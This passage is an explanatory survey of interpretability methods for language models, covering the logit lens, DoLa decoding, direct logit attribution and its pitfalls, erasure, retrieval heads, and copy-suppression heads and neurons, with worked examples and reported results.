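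Rank trajectories are more reliable when an intervention supports them. For multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the valid options A to D gather at the top of the tuned lens ranking by the middle layers, and that the model chooses among them afterwards. They tested this by taking the stream from a run in which the model labelled a text as positive or negative, and inserting it while the model answered a multiple-choice question. The model still answered with a letter after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the layer that the lens had indicated. In Llama3-8B, the lens indicated too late a layer, partly because "neutral", which was not an allowed answer, ranked among the top tokens.

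### Decoding by contrasting layers

DoLa, a decoding method from Chuang and colleagues (2024), uses the logit lens to choose the model's output. Its premise is that later layers contribute factual knowledge, so a token whose probability rises in the later layers is more likely to be correct. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure and test it on more models.

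At each step, DoLa computes the lens distribution at a set of earlier layers and picks the one that differs most from the final distribution. It then scores each token by the logarithm of the ratio of its final probability to its probability at that earlier layer. DoLa excludes tokens whose final probability is too far below that of the top token, so that it doesn't choose an implausible token just because its probability rose from almost nothing. A softmax over the remaining scores gives the new probabilities.

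Suppose the probability of "London" rises from 40% at the earlier layer to 50% at the final layer, while "Paris" rises from 10% to 40%. Ordinary greedy decoding outputs "London". The ratio of final to earlier probability is 1.25 for "London" and 4 for "Paris", so if no other token passes the threshold, DoLa gives "Paris" 76% and outputs it, even though "London" ranks higher at the final layer.

Da Silva and colleagues ran DoLa on ten models from seven families. TruthfulQA asks questions that tempt people into common falsehoods, and FACTOR asks the model to prefer a factually correct continuation of a news text. Each cell gives accuracy without DoLa and then with it:

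| Model | TruthfulQA | FACTOR |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 26% → 32% | 58% → 63% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% → 26% | 51% → 48% |
| Llama 2 7B | 29% → 29% | 72% → 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| Mistral 7B | 32% → 32% | 76% → 76% |
| OLMo 7B | 25% → 25% | 67% → 67% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% → 37% | 69% → 68% |
| Llama 2 70B | 37% → 34% | 83% → 82% |
| Llama 3 70B | 35% → 35% | 85% → 86% |
| Qwen 2 72B | 44% → 39% | 82% → 82% |

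Only Llama 7B improved on both, and Llama was the only model family in the original study. These figures use the best settings found for each model, so they probably overstate the method's benefit. The original study also added up DoLa's raw scores as if they were log-probabilities, which can favour or penalise longer answers. Correcting this reduced Llama 7B's gain on another TruthfulQA measure from 23 points to 11.

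To explain the failures, Da Silva and colleagues tracked the lens probabilities of correct and incorrect answers on TruthfulQA. Both stayed low through the early layers and began to rise sharply at the same layer. An early layer is then of little use to DoLa, because the contrast raises the score of the wrong answer as well as the right one. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, because the same pattern appears in Llama 7B and Pythia 6.9B, the two models that DoLa did improve on TruthfulQA.

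## What does direct logit attribution say about one component?

The logit lens reads the running total in the residual stream. Direct logit attribution (DLA) takes the vector that one component wrote and measures how much that vector adds to a token's final logit. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the model and record the component's output at the position where the model predicts the next token.
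2. Divide that vector by $s$, the scale of the final normalisation on the same run.
3. Take the dot product with the token's unembedding direction.
4. Subtract the same quantity for the average token or for a named rival.

In one line, with $c$ for the component's output and $u_{\text{ref}}$ for the average or the rival's unembedding direction:

$$\text{DLA}_t(c) = \frac{1}{s}\,c\cdot(u_t - u_{\text{ref}})$$

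Suppose a head in a model with a three-dimensional residual stream writes (3, −1, 2), and the final scale is 4. The unembedding direction is (2, 0, 1) for "Paris" and (2, 1, 0) for "London", and the average over the vocabulary is (1, 1, 0). The dot products of the head's output with these three vectors are 8, 5 and 2, and dividing by 4 gives 2.0, 1.25 and 0.5. The head raises the logit of "Paris" by 2.0, which is 1.5 more than it raises the average logit and 0.75 more than it raises the logit of "London".

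*Every Component Is a Lookup* subtracts the average token and describes the result as a measure of how much a component raises the token's probability, which is only roughly right. In the earlier four-token example, update A raised "Paris" relative to the average token but lowered its probability.

The same calculation works for components smaller than a head or a layer, such as neurons. In their primer, Ferrando and colleagues multiply a neuron's activation by the dot product of its fixed output vector and the unembedding direction. The sign of the result depends on both factors, so a neuron whose output vector points away from the unembedding direction for "Paris" raises the logit of "Paris" whenever its activation is negative.

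An attention head's output is a sum of terms, one for each position it reads from. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) adds up these terms over two parts of a prompt to compare how much each part contributes to the next token's logit. Its formula leaves out the normalisation. Omitting the division by $s$ preserves the signs and order of the contributions within a run, but contributions from different prompts are no longer on the same scale. Omitting the learned gains can also change a contribution's sign, because they scale some dimensions of the stream more than others.

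The names for this method vary. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) projects the outputs of single neurons and calls this the logit lens. *Explaining the Explainer* (2026), a study of transformers that find formulas to fit data, uses "direct logit attribution" to mean ablation, which is patching a component out and measuring the change in the logit. It found that this procedure needed almost all the components to reproduce the model's behaviour, but that result is not evidence about the projection described here.

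### Why subtracting two lens readings gives a different number

The change in the lens reading across a layer differs from the layer's contribution because the scale changes too. Suppose a model's last layer adds 4 to the raw score of "Paris" and 1 to that of "London", where the raw score is the dot product before division by the scale. The layer also enlarges the stream, which raises the scale from 2 to 3.

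| | "Paris" | "London" | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score before the layer | 20 | 14 | 6 |
| Lens logit before (scale 2) | 10 | 7 | 3 |
| Raw score after the layer | 24 | 15 | 9 |
| Lens logit after (scale 3) | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| Change in lens logit | −2 | −2 | 0 |
| Layer's contribution (DLA) | +1.33 | +0.33 | +1 |

The lens logit of "Paris" falls by 2 although the layer wrote in favour of "Paris". Leaving out the constant bias, the two quantities are related by

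$$z_t^{(l)} - z_t^{(l-1)} = \frac{c_l\cdot u_t}{s_l} + \left(\frac{s_{l-1}}{s_l} - 1\right) z_t^{(l-1)}$$

The first term is the layer's contribution at the new scale. The second term is the shrinkage of everything that earlier layers wrote. For "Paris" they are +1.33 and −3.33, which add up to −2.

The DLA terms add up to the final logit, and the lens changes add up to the final logit minus the reading before the first layer. The lens changes include the shrinkage from normalization at whichever layer enlarged the stream, while DLA divides every component's output by the same final scale.

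DLA is therefore the better guide to what a layer wrote, but a positive contribution doesn't guarantee that the token's position relative to other tokens improved. In the example, the layer contributes +1 to the margin of "Paris" over "London", but the margin stays at 3. The larger scale cut the margin from earlier layers from 3 to 2, and the layer's own contribution brought it back to 3.

An earlier layer's contribution to a logit also depends on the final scale. If more layers followed this one and brought the scale to 6, this layer's contribution to the "Paris" logit would be 0.67 instead of 1.33, even though it wrote the same vector.

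The example also shows how DLA can disagree in sign with the direct effect Baroni and colleagues measured. If the scale adjusts, removing the last layer's output raises the logit of "Paris" from 8 back to 10, so the direct effect is −2, while DLA gives +1.33. A single head rarely changes the scale by this much, so the disagreement should usually be smaller. It may also be smaller for margins than for the raw logits the team compared, because changing the scale moves every logit in proportion to its size.

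The two methods sometimes agree well. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* compared the projections of neurons in the second-to-last MLP layer with their direct effects, measured by replacing each neuron's output only on its direct path to the logits. The results were essentially identical except in magnitude.

### Models without the changing scale

This complication disappears if the scale is the same on every input. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) was the first version of a project that Baroni and colleagues later extended to all four sizes of GPT-2. In each normalisation layer, they replaced the standard deviation with a constant close to its average. Replacing every standard deviation at once broke the model irreparably, so they replaced one at a time and trained the model a little after each replacement.

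On held-out web text, the resulting models had a loss 0.01 to 0.07 higher than models trained for just as long with normalisation intact. On another collection, the largest model did so badly on a few texts that its average loss rose from 2.4 to 130, although its median loss barely changed.

In these models, the difference between two lens readings equals both the DLA value and the direct effect. Baroni and colleagues also found that the extra training alone did not close the gap between DLA and the direct effect. When they gave GPT-2 small the same amount of training but kept normalisation, the average gap was 58% of the average effect, compared with 49% in the original model. The altered models are useful stand-ins for the originals, but the team advises caution because the internals are similar but not identical.

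A constant scale doesn't suit every model. In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on artificial tasks and tried to replace every scale with a constant. Some of the tasks used formal languages, which are sets of strings defined by simple rules. On 14 of these languages, the model also worked on strings longer than any in its training. In 5 of the 14, the changing scale played an important part in the model's predictions. DLA would miss that part because it treats the scale as a given number, even though the components compute it together.

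### Large contributions that cancel

Even with a fixed scale, a list of contributions can be hard to interpret because most of them cancel. In the preprint *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) measured this cancellation in eighteen models. Oskin trained the main model, which uses the architecture of GPT-2 small. Five more differ from it only in their MLP neurons. Other groups trained the remaining twelve, which range from 124 million to 7 billion parameters and include GPT-2, Llama, Qwen and Mistral models.

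Oskin counts each MLP neuron and each single dimension of an attention head's output as one component, which makes 46,080 in the main model. The score for each is its DLA value relative to the average token. He then asks how many components it takes, starting with the largest, to reach 90% of the total. The answer depends on which total he uses:

| Total | Components needed for 90% |
|---|---|
| Net: positive contributions minus negative ones | 53 |
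| Positive contributions only | 11,974 |
| All contributions, ignoring their signs | 23,971 |

These are medians over 115 predictions to which the model gave a probability of at least 0.3. The counts differ so much because, in this model, the contributions against the predicted token are a median of 20 times the net total. Across the eighteen models, the median ratio is seven.

For example, suppose one head adds 5 to a token's logit, another adds 4, thirty neurons add 1 each and twenty-nine neurons subtract 1 each. The net total is 10, and the two heads alone add up to 90% of it. The positive contributions add up to 39, and reaching 90% of that takes 29 components. The absolute values add up to 68, and reaching 90% of that takes 55 of the 61 components.

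Oskin argues that the net total is the right one to use because it is what the model outputs. He attributes the rest to maintaining the residual stream. About three quarters of what a layer adds is a fixed linear function of the stream it receives, whatever token the model is about to predict. The opposing contributions are also spread thinly over many components. He supports the short list with removal tests, where removing its top components changed the prediction far more often than removing random ones.

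The net count is useful, but "53 components carry 90% of the prediction" is easy to misread. If the opposing contributions are 20 times the net total, the positive ones are about 21 times the net total, so the leading 53 components provide only about 4% of all the positive contributions. Using the net count means treating the other 96% as cancelled by the negative contributions. In the small example, the two heads are the smallest group that adds up to 90% of the net total, but any nine of the thirty neurons also add up to 90%.

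The count also depends on the prediction. Oskin found that confident predictions need fewer components, so counts from studies with different confidence thresholds aren't comparable. The 90% cutoff matters much less. In the models he checked, moving it to 80% or 99% changed the count by at most about a quarter.

The amount of cancellation matters more than the number of components that lower a token's logit. A winning token's negative contributions typically add up to several times its net total, so finding a component that lowered its logit is unremarkable unless the contribution is unusually large or follows a consistent pattern. The sign of a contribution also has to come from the actual run. In models with gated MLP layers, where a neuron's activation is the product of two terms, nearly half the components that carried a prediction had negative activations, so reading those neurons from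 their weights alone would give the wrong sign.

### Erasure in a four-layer model

Some cancellation happens because a later component responds to a particular earlier one. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a clear case in GELU-4L, a small model with four layers of eight heads each and a 512-dimensional residual stream. In what they call erasure, a component writes a vector, later components use it, and then another component reads it and writes its negative. Models may learn to do this because it frees space in the stream, which has far fewer dimensions than the model has neurons and head outputs.

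To detect erasure, they measured how much of a vector $b$ is present in another vector $a$:

$$\text{PR}(a,b) = \frac{a\cdot b}{\lVert b\rVert^2}$$

This projection ratio is 1 if $a$ contains all of $b$, 0 if $a$ contains none of $b$, and −1 if $a$ contains the negative of $b$. The team used each component's output as $b$ and the residual stream at successive depths as $a$, on 300 samples of the model's training text.

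Head L0H2 (head 2 in layer 0, with both numbers counted from zero) stood out. The ratio rose to about 1 when the head wrote its output, stayed there until the end of layer 1, and dropped to 0.12 after the attention heads in layer 2 wrote theirs. Six of the eight heads in layer 2 consistently wrote in the opposite direction to L0H2, and together they erased a median of 90.7% of its output. In a quarter of cases they erased more than 112% of it, which would leave a small vector in the opposite direction.

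The opposite directions could have been a coincidence, so the team tested whether the six heads were responding to L0H2. They subtracted L0H2's output from the stream that these heads use to compute what they write, and left everything else unchanged. This raised the projection ratio after layer 2's attention from 0.12 to 0.91, which shows that the six heads had been reading L0H2's output and writing its negative. The ratio still fell in later layers, so other components probably help erase L0H2's output too.

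Erasure creates misleading pairs of entries in a DLA table. Janiak and colleagues computed how much L0H2 contributed to the margin between the model's top two predictions at every position in 30 texts. They did the same for the part of the six heads' output that depended on L0H2, and the two contributions had a correlation of −0.702. For each unit that L0H2 appeared to add to the margin, the six heads took away 0.61 on average. This is less than 90.7%, the share of the whole vector that disappears, because it measures the effect on one margin at a time.

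The team then looked for prompts on which DLA would give L0H2 undeserved credit. They chose four tokens whose unembedding directions line up with L0H2's usual output. For each token, they wrote a prompt that made it the model's top prediction.

| Prompt | Top prediction | Runner-up | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" | "bottom" | "top" | 1.07 |
| "I went to university at Michigan" | "State" | "University" | 1.89 |
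| The start of a Python class, ending in "def" | "__" | "get" | 3.02 |
| "The church I go to is the Seventh-day Adventist" | "Church" | "church" | 0.94 |

On all four prompts, DLA assigned L0H2 a substantial contribution to the margin. The team then replaced L0H2's input with each of 300 unrelated texts. If the head had computed from the cupboard sentence that "bottom" should follow, its contribution should have fallen sharply, but it hardly changed. When they repeated the test on four other heads with high DLA values on these prompts, those heads' contributions changed greatly.

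Janiak and colleagues conclude that L0H2 doesn't directly contribute to these predictions. That conclusion depends on both the replacement test and the finding that later heads cancel most of what L0H2 writes. The replacement test isn't enough by itself, because a head that always favours "bottom" over "top" would also pass it and could still affect the output. L0H2 may still matter indirectly, since other components can read its output before later heads cancel it.

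In this case, L0H2 writes a vector on nearly any text, and the six heads remove it. The DLA values correctly show that L0H2 writes towards "bottom" and the six heads write against it, and all the terms add up to the correct logit. But someone who looked at only one of these entries would wrongly conclude that L0H2 predicts "bottom" or that the six heads suppress it.

The study doesn't show how common the problem is, because it covers only one head in one small model, chosen because its erasure was so clear. Janiak and colleagues recommend averaging DLA over prompts with different correct answers. A head that favours "bottom" on every text will help on some of these prompts and hurt on others, so its average contribution should be small. They also recommend activation patching, which captures a component's indirect effects as well as its direct effect.

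### Components that act through later ones

DLA measures only a component's direct effect on the logits. An early MLP layer may mainly influence where a later head attends, with any direct effect on the logits being incidental. Its output still has a dot product with every unembedding direction, so DLA still produces a ranked list of tokens for it. Huang and colleagues warn that such a list describes a side effect of the component and can suggest an illusory interpretation.

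They instead follow the component's output along each path that matters. If the path runs through a later head, they multiply the output by that head's matrices. If it runs through a later MLP layer, they pass the output through that layer. They apply the unembedding after these steps. If a path ends in a head's attention pattern, they examine which pairs of inputs produce high attention instead of producing a list of tokens.

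The number of paths grows exponentially with depth, which limits this approach. For a four-layer model trained to find the most frequent character in a string, writing out every path as a program took 16,201,616 lines. Removing the paths that made no difference left three lines. Models trained on ordinary text are unlikely to simplify this much.

A component's direct effect on another component can matter as much as its direct effect on the logits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) measures these connections with gradients, which show how much one quantity changes when another changes slightly. Because an ordinary gradient mixes direct and indirect effects, the method blocks the gradient from flowing through any part of the model except the source component, then multiplies the result by the source's activation. The source and target components can be directly connected even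 when they are many layers apart, because the residual stream carries the source's output past everything in between.

### Finding retrieval heads by what they write

Despite these limits, DLA can find components that matter. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, used it to look for heads that retrieve an answer from a long text. Earlier methods looked for heads that attend to the answer and copy it, so they can miss heads that read one word and write another, as when a model has to answer "Yuki" from a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. In the paper's illustration, one head gives "Eiffel Tower" 30% of its attention but contributes nothing to the logit of "Yuki", while another gives it only 8% but contributes 1.3.

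For each head, the method computes the contribution to the correct answer's logit from the sentence that contains the answer. It then subtracts the average contribution from an equally long stretch of the remaining text. The subtraction removes any tendency of the head to raise the answer's logit regardless of which text it attends to. The score requires only one run of the model per question.

To test the scores, the researchers disabled the highest-scoring heads by replacing the vector that determines where each head looks with an average. They measured the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones on a scale from 0 to 1. In Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, disabling 50 heads had these effects:

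| How the 50 heads were chosen | Overlap with correct answers |
|---|---|
| None disabled | 0.401 |
| Contribution to the answer's logit | 0.000 |
| Attention only, with the same subtraction | 0.148 |
| Copying score from tasks with literal answers | 0.292 |
| Copying score from the same task | 0.337 |

When the team disabled random heads, the overlap stayed between 0.358 and 0.402. When they disabled the highest-scoring heads, arithmetic and the recall of well-known facts also stayed at their normal level, so the damage was fairly specific to retrieval.

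The DLA score selects heads by what they write, while the attention-only version selects them by where they attend. Disabling the heads selected by DLA did more damage than disabling those selected by attention alone in three of six models, similar damage in two, and less in Gemma-3-27B. In that model, disabling 20 heads reduced the overlap to 0.369 when they were selected by DLA and to 0.118 when they were selected by attention alone.

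This test could be circular. The method selects heads that raise the answer's logit, so disabling them might damage the answer even if they played no part in retrieval. As a control, the researchers disabled the heads with the most negative scores, and the overlap hardly changed. They describe these as heads that raise the answer's logit from elsewhere in the text. But a head also gets a negative score if it lowers the answer's logit when it reads the relevant sentence. If the group includes many such heads, disabling it would remove both increases and decreases in the answer's logit, so a small net change would be unsurprising. The results on arithmetic and factual recall are better evidence that the selected heads are specific to retrieval.

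In an appendix, Gema and colleagues list three reasons the score can differ from a head's true effect, from least to most severe for early heads. The first is the final normalisation. The second is that later heads can amplify or cancel the head's output. If a head adds 2 to the answer's logit and this causes later heads to subtract 3, the score is positive although the head's overall effect is −1. The third is that a later MLP layer may turn the head's output into the answer, in which case the score misses the head's contribution entirely.

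These errors make conclusions about individual heads unreliable. Gema and colleagues compared the ten highest-scoring heads with the ten that had the largest effects under activation patching. The lists shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore treat the selected heads as important collectively and don't claim that each one matters by itself.

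## Which heads and neurons lower the logits of particular tokens?

Contributions to a logit mostly cancel, so nearly every token has some components that lower its logit. A few components do this in a pattern that researchers can describe and predict. The best-studied are heads 10.7 and 11.10 of GPT-2 small, the two that lower the logit of "Mary" in the sentence about Mary and John.

### Name movers and negative name movers

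Wang and colleagues looked for the heads that affect the two names' logits most directly. They replaced one head's output at a time, as in the test described earlier, and held every other head at its original output. The change could then reach the logits only through the residual stream and the later MLP layers. Direct logit attribution is slightly narrower because it also leaves out the effect through those MLP layers. Replacing head 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 sharply reduced the margin of "Mary" over "John", while replacing 10.7 or 11.10 sharply increased it.

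The first three heads are called "name mover heads". On average, they place 59% of their attention on the correct name. The more attention they place on a name, the more they write in its unembedding direction, with a correlation above 0.81.

To check that the heads copy names in general, the researchers examined their weights. Each head's OV matrix turns what the head reads at a position into what it writes. The researchers took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by this matrix and unembedded the result to see what the head would write if it attended only to that name. For each name mover, the name was among the top five tokens in more than 95% of 1,000 samples, compared with less than 20% for the average head.

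When the team reversed the sign of the OV matrix for heads 10.7 and 11.10, the name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for the average head. These heads therefore read names as the name movers do but write in the opposite direction, and the paper calls them negative name mover heads.

The paper also measures how much they matter together, in a test that runs the circuit's 26 heads normally and replaces all other heads' outputs with averages.

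| Negative heads removed from the circuit | Average margin of the correct name |
|---|---|
| 11.10 | 3.13 |
| 10.7 | 3.27 |
| Both | 4.07 |

Removing head 10.7 after head 11.10 raised the margin by 0.94, about a quarter of the full model's margin of 3.56. The paper gives two different margins for the intact circuit, about 3.10 and 2.62. With either figure, removing one of these heads alone raises the margin less than removing it after the other. One explanation is that 11.10, which runs later, lowers the correct name's logit more when 10.7 has not already lowered it.

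The two negative heads also act on tokens other than names. Wang and colleagues gave the model a sequence of 100 random tokens twice in a row, so the first copy determined every token in the second. In the second copy, the heads again lowered the logit of the correct next token.

### Copy suppression in head 10.7

McDougall and colleagues explained both results with a single mechanism, which they call copy suppression. It has three steps, which the text "All's fair in love and" illustrates:

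1. Components in earlier layers predict a token that already appears in the text, in this case "love".
2. Head 10.7 attends from the last position back to the earlier "love".
3. The head writes a vector that points against the unembedding direction of "love", which lowers its logit.

The model then predicts "war". Without the head, it predicts "love" again.

The head does the same thing in the sentence about Mary and John, after the name movers in layer 9 have written "Mary". The prediction doesn't change there, because "Mary" leads by more than "love" did.

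The team checked the third step using the weights alone, by computing a large table:

$$W_U\,W_{OV}\,\text{MLP}_0(W_E)$$

Read from right to left, this expression takes a token's embedding, passes it through the first MLP layer, applies the head's OV matrix and unembeds the result. (In GPT-2 small, the first MLP layer's output seems to identify tokens more than the raw embedding does.) The column for "love" shows how much the head would add to each token's logit if it attended only to "love", ignoring the normalisation. If the head suppresses copying, the entry for "love" in that column should be among the most negative.

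For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token itself was among the ten most lowered tokens. A randomly chosen token would be among those ten about 0.02% of the time. The exceptions included many function words, such as "of", "that" and "the".

A similar calculation supports the second step. It used a query made only from one token's unembedding direction, as if the stream predicted that token and contained nothing else. For 95.72% of tokens, the head's attention score was highest for the same token in the text. The match was much weaker when the query was made from the token's embedding, passed through the first MLP layer. This is evidence against the head simply matching similar vectors, which it might do because GPT-2 small uses one matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The head seems to respond to the token the model is predicting, not to the token at its current position.

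These calculations use artificial inputs, so the team also ran the model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They took every case in which head 10.7 gave a token more than 10% of its attention and measured what the head wrote as a result. In 78.24% of these cases, the attended token was among the ten tokens whose logits were lowered most.

In 42% of cases, the attended token was among the ten tokens the head lowered most, but it wasn't the most lowered. Nine times out of ten, the most lowered token was a related form. For example, attending to "prisons" lowered "prison" most, and attending to "Wrap" lowered "wrapping" most. A test that looks only for the exact repeated token would underestimate the head's effect.

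### How much of the head's effect does this explain?

McDougall and colleagues estimate that copy suppression explains 76.9% of head 10.7's effect. To get this figure, they removed everything else the head does and measured how far the model's predictions moved:

- They kept what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the logit lens rates most probable at the current position, and replaced the rest with an average.
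- From what remained, they kept only the part along each attended token's own unembedding direction, and only if it was negative.

They compared the resulting predictions with the original ones using the KL divergence, $D_{\text{CSPA}}$. They did the same after replacing the head's whole direct effect with an average, which gives $D_{\text{MA}}$. The share explained is

$$1-\frac{D_{\text{CSPA}}}{D_{\text{MA}}}$$

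If replacing the whole head moved the predictions by 0.100 and the reduced version moved them by 0.023, the share would be 77%. The share was 95.2% when only the tokens the head reads from were restricted, and 81.1% when only what it writes was restricted, so most of what the account misses is in what the head writes. In the 1% of cases where removing the head mattered most, the share rose to 88.1%.

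Head 10.7 scored highest, but its 76.9% is less impressive given that many other heads in the last three layers scored above 50% under the same kind of restriction. Copy suppression also explained only 45% when the team compared absolute changes in loss instead of KL divergence. KL divergence gives little weight to changes in already unlikely tokens, and the reduced head can't make such changes because it reads only from tokens the model predicts as likely.

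The team also doesn't fully know what triggers the head. Restricting its queries to the unembedding directions of tokens in the text recovered less of its effect, so the head must also respond to something else in the residual stream.

### Why a lower logit can reduce the loss

Suppose earlier layers give "love" a probability of 50% and "war" 30%, and the head lowers the logit of "love" by 1. The probability of "love" falls to 27% and that of "war" rises to 44%, although the head did not raise the logit of "war".

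The loss falls by 0.38 if the text continues with any token other than "love", such as "war", and rises by 0.62 if it continues with "love". Lowering the logit of "love" therefore reduces the average loss if "love" is the right continuation less than 38% of the time. The model gave "love" a probability of 50%, so the head helps in this example if the earlier layers were clearly overconfident.

Head 10.7 reduces GPT-2 small's loss very slightly on average. Removing the head's direct effect on the logits raised the average loss, which is about 3, by 0.0102, and removing its indirect effects raised it by 0.0016. Half of the benefit comes from 5% of the predictions. McDougall and colleagues sampled from that 5% and found that 80% of the cases met their criteria for copy suppression. In one case, the text reads "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe", and the head lowers the logit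 for a third "Adobe" in favour of "passwords".

The head worsens the prediction almost as often as it improves it. It does harm in the sentences about Mary and John, for example, because the repeated name is the right answer. Most heads in the last three layers also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of predictions.

It is still unclear why training produces negative heads. Wang and colleagues suggested that they hedge the model's predictions, which lowers its loss when it is wrong. Consistent with this, McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 spreads out the predicted distribution and reduces the model's overconfidence, whereas most heads do the opposite. But that could be a side effect of correcting for early layers that copy too much. The heads may also counteract a tendency to repeat the current token, caused by the shared embedding matrix. This can't be the full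 explanation, because models with separate matrices also have negative heads.

### Do these heads suppress false statements?

Heads that suppress copying can appear to favour true answers. Given the prompt "Redefine: The official language of Australia is Indonesian. The official language of Australia is", GPT-2 small usually copies "Indonesian". Ortu and colleagues found that heads 10.7 and 11.10 favour the true answer on such prompts, and suggested that they do so by suppressing the copying of the false one.

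Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, repeated this work and tested the explanation. They first multiplied the attention that the two heads pay to the false answer. Multiplying it by ten raised the number of true answers on 10,000 prompts from 412 to 5,274, but multiplying it by 100 damaged the model, which then gave only 70 true answers. For random heads in the same layers, multiplying this attention by up to ten had little effect.

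They then replaced the false statement in each prompt with the true one, so that copying gave the right answer. Strengthening the heads steadily lowered the share of right answers, which was below 70% for GPT-2 small with ten times the attention. The corresponding heads in Pythia 6.9B, a larger model, gave a similar result, and when that model missed the answer it mostly produced "the" or "also". The heads therefore suppress copying in general, whether the statement is true or false.

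The heads can remove the false answer from first place, but whether the true answer replaces it depends on what the rest of the model contributes. In 62% of the GPT-2 prompts, the subject's name contained the true answer. With ten times the attention, the model gave the true answer on 71% of those prompts but on only 23% of the others, where it gave neither candidate 45% of the time.

Campregher and colleagues also found heads whose direction depends on the subject. In Pythia 6.9B, head 24.5 favoured the false answer in some categories and the true one in others. Its average contribution to the margin between the two was only 0.03, but the standard deviation was 0.78. Averaging over prompts helps to expose heads like L0H2 in GELU-4L, but it would make this head look inactive.

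### Suppression heads in other models

Much of this evidence comes from GPT-2 small, a model from 2019. McDougall and colleagues found copy-suppressing heads in several other model families, including Pythia models of about 6 billion parameters. They found them in Llama 2 7B and 13B too, but each head's contribution was much smaller. They suggest that models with more heads spread copy suppression across more of them.

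On the sentences about Mary and John, the contributions in the Llama 2 models were smaller still, and the heads didn't divide into one group that raised the correct name's logit and another that lowered it. Larger models may therefore do this task differently. *Copying Before Suppression* has since found heads that lower the logit of a wrongly repeated name in three more models, all with about a billion parameters or fewer. Copy suppression seems fairly widespread, but a single head that does as much of it as head 10.7 may be a feature of small models. None of these studies covers a model above 13 billion parameters.

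### Reading a neuron's effect from its weights

For a neuron with output vector $v$ and activation $m$, Geva and colleagues in 2022 split the effect on a token into two factors:

$$m\,(u_t\cdot v)$$

The dot product $u_t\cdot v$ depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it for every token and sort the vocabulary by it without running the model. The activation depends on the text but is the same for every token in the vocabulary.

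Graduate students examined the top 30 tokens for 120 neurons in GPT-2 small and looked for shared themes. They matched 37% of the tokens to a concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. One neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea", "soda" and "sushi". A neuron that fires strongly also lowers the logits of the tokens at the bottom of its sorted list, as directly as it raises the logits of those at the top.

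*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) studies neurons that raise or lower the logits of particular tokens in five GPT-2 medium models. For each neuron, it computes the cosine between the neuron's output vector and every token's unembedding direction, then summarizes the distribution of these cosines by its kurtosis and skew. Kurtosis is high when a few values lie far from the rest, and skew shows which side they are on. If a neuron has a cosine of −0.3 with 10 tokens out of 1,000 and zero with the rest, the kurtosis is 98 and the skew is −9.8. A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3 and no skew.

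The paper distinguishes these types:

| Type | Shape of the distribution | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction neuron | High kurtosis, positive skew | Raises numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are usually years |
| Suppression neuron | High kurtosis, negative skew | Lowers tokens that contain an open parenthesis |
| Partition neuron | High variance | Raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers the others |

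The paper explicitly revises the title of Geva and colleagues' study, which said that MLP layers build predictions by promoting concepts. It claims that late MLP layers build predictions by both promoting and suppressing concepts. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. Geva and colleagues measured how the ten most dominant neurons in each layer scored the leading candidate on real text. The later paper classified neurons by their weights, which don't show how often or how strongly a neuron fires.

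Geva and colleagues also measured many negative scores. In the 24-layer GPT-2, the lowest score they report from a dominant neuron was −4.9 for tokens that took first place and kept it, and −3.6 for tokens that lost it. So tokens that kept first place could also receive strong downward contributions.

### Neurons that lower logits through the normalisation

Some neurons lower a token's logit by raising the final scale *s*, without writing against the token's unembedding direction. In the earlier example, "Mary" has a logit of 14, "John" 11 and "them" 9.5, and *s* is 10. Suppose a neuron adds a vector that is as long as the rest of the residual stream and at right angles to it and to all three unembedding directions. The scale rises by a factor of $\sqrt{2}$, to 14.1. The logits fall to 9.9, 7.8 and 6.7, and the probability of "Mary" falls from 94% to 86%.

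The neuron lowered the logit of "Mary" by 4.1, but direct logit attribution would give it a contribution of zero to every token.

*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* describes a neuron that acts this way. Fixing its activation at larger values greatly increased the final scale, while the rank of the true next token mostly stayed the same. To find such neurons, including the entropy neurons mentioned earlier, researchers have to look at the scale or the spread of the predicted probabilities, because a list of the tokens these neurons promote would be nearly meaningless.

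### When a negative activation reverses the list

A negative activation flips the sign of everything a neuron writes, so the tokens at the top of the neuron's list, whose logits a positive activation would raise most, are the ones it lowers most.

This rarely matters in GPT-2, whose activation function, GELU, never goes below about −0.17. It matters much more in the gated MLP layers of many newer models, where the activation is

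$$m=\text{Swish}(w_{\text{gate}}\cdot x)\,(w_{\text{in}}\cdot x)$$

Here *x* is the normalised residual stream. Swish never goes below about −0.28, but the second term can be large and of either sign. The activation can therefore be strongly negative when the gate is open and the second term is negative, or weakly negative when the gate is slightly below zero and the second term is positive.

*Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality* (2025) describes the second case in OLMo, an open language model. One neuron's output vector points away from "again", which suggests that the neuron suppresses the word. But when the gate is weakly negative and the other term is positive, the neuron raises the logit of "again". The paper also reports the strongest activations in both directions from a search of 20 million tokens of OLMo's training text. For many of the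 neurons examined, one direction was much stronger than the other, so these activations can show which end of the token list usually matters.

In 2026, Oskin measured how often ignoring the sign leads to wrong predictions. For each component that had carried a prediction, he listed the tokens it should promote according to its weights, amplified the component, and checked whether those tokens' logits moved as expected.

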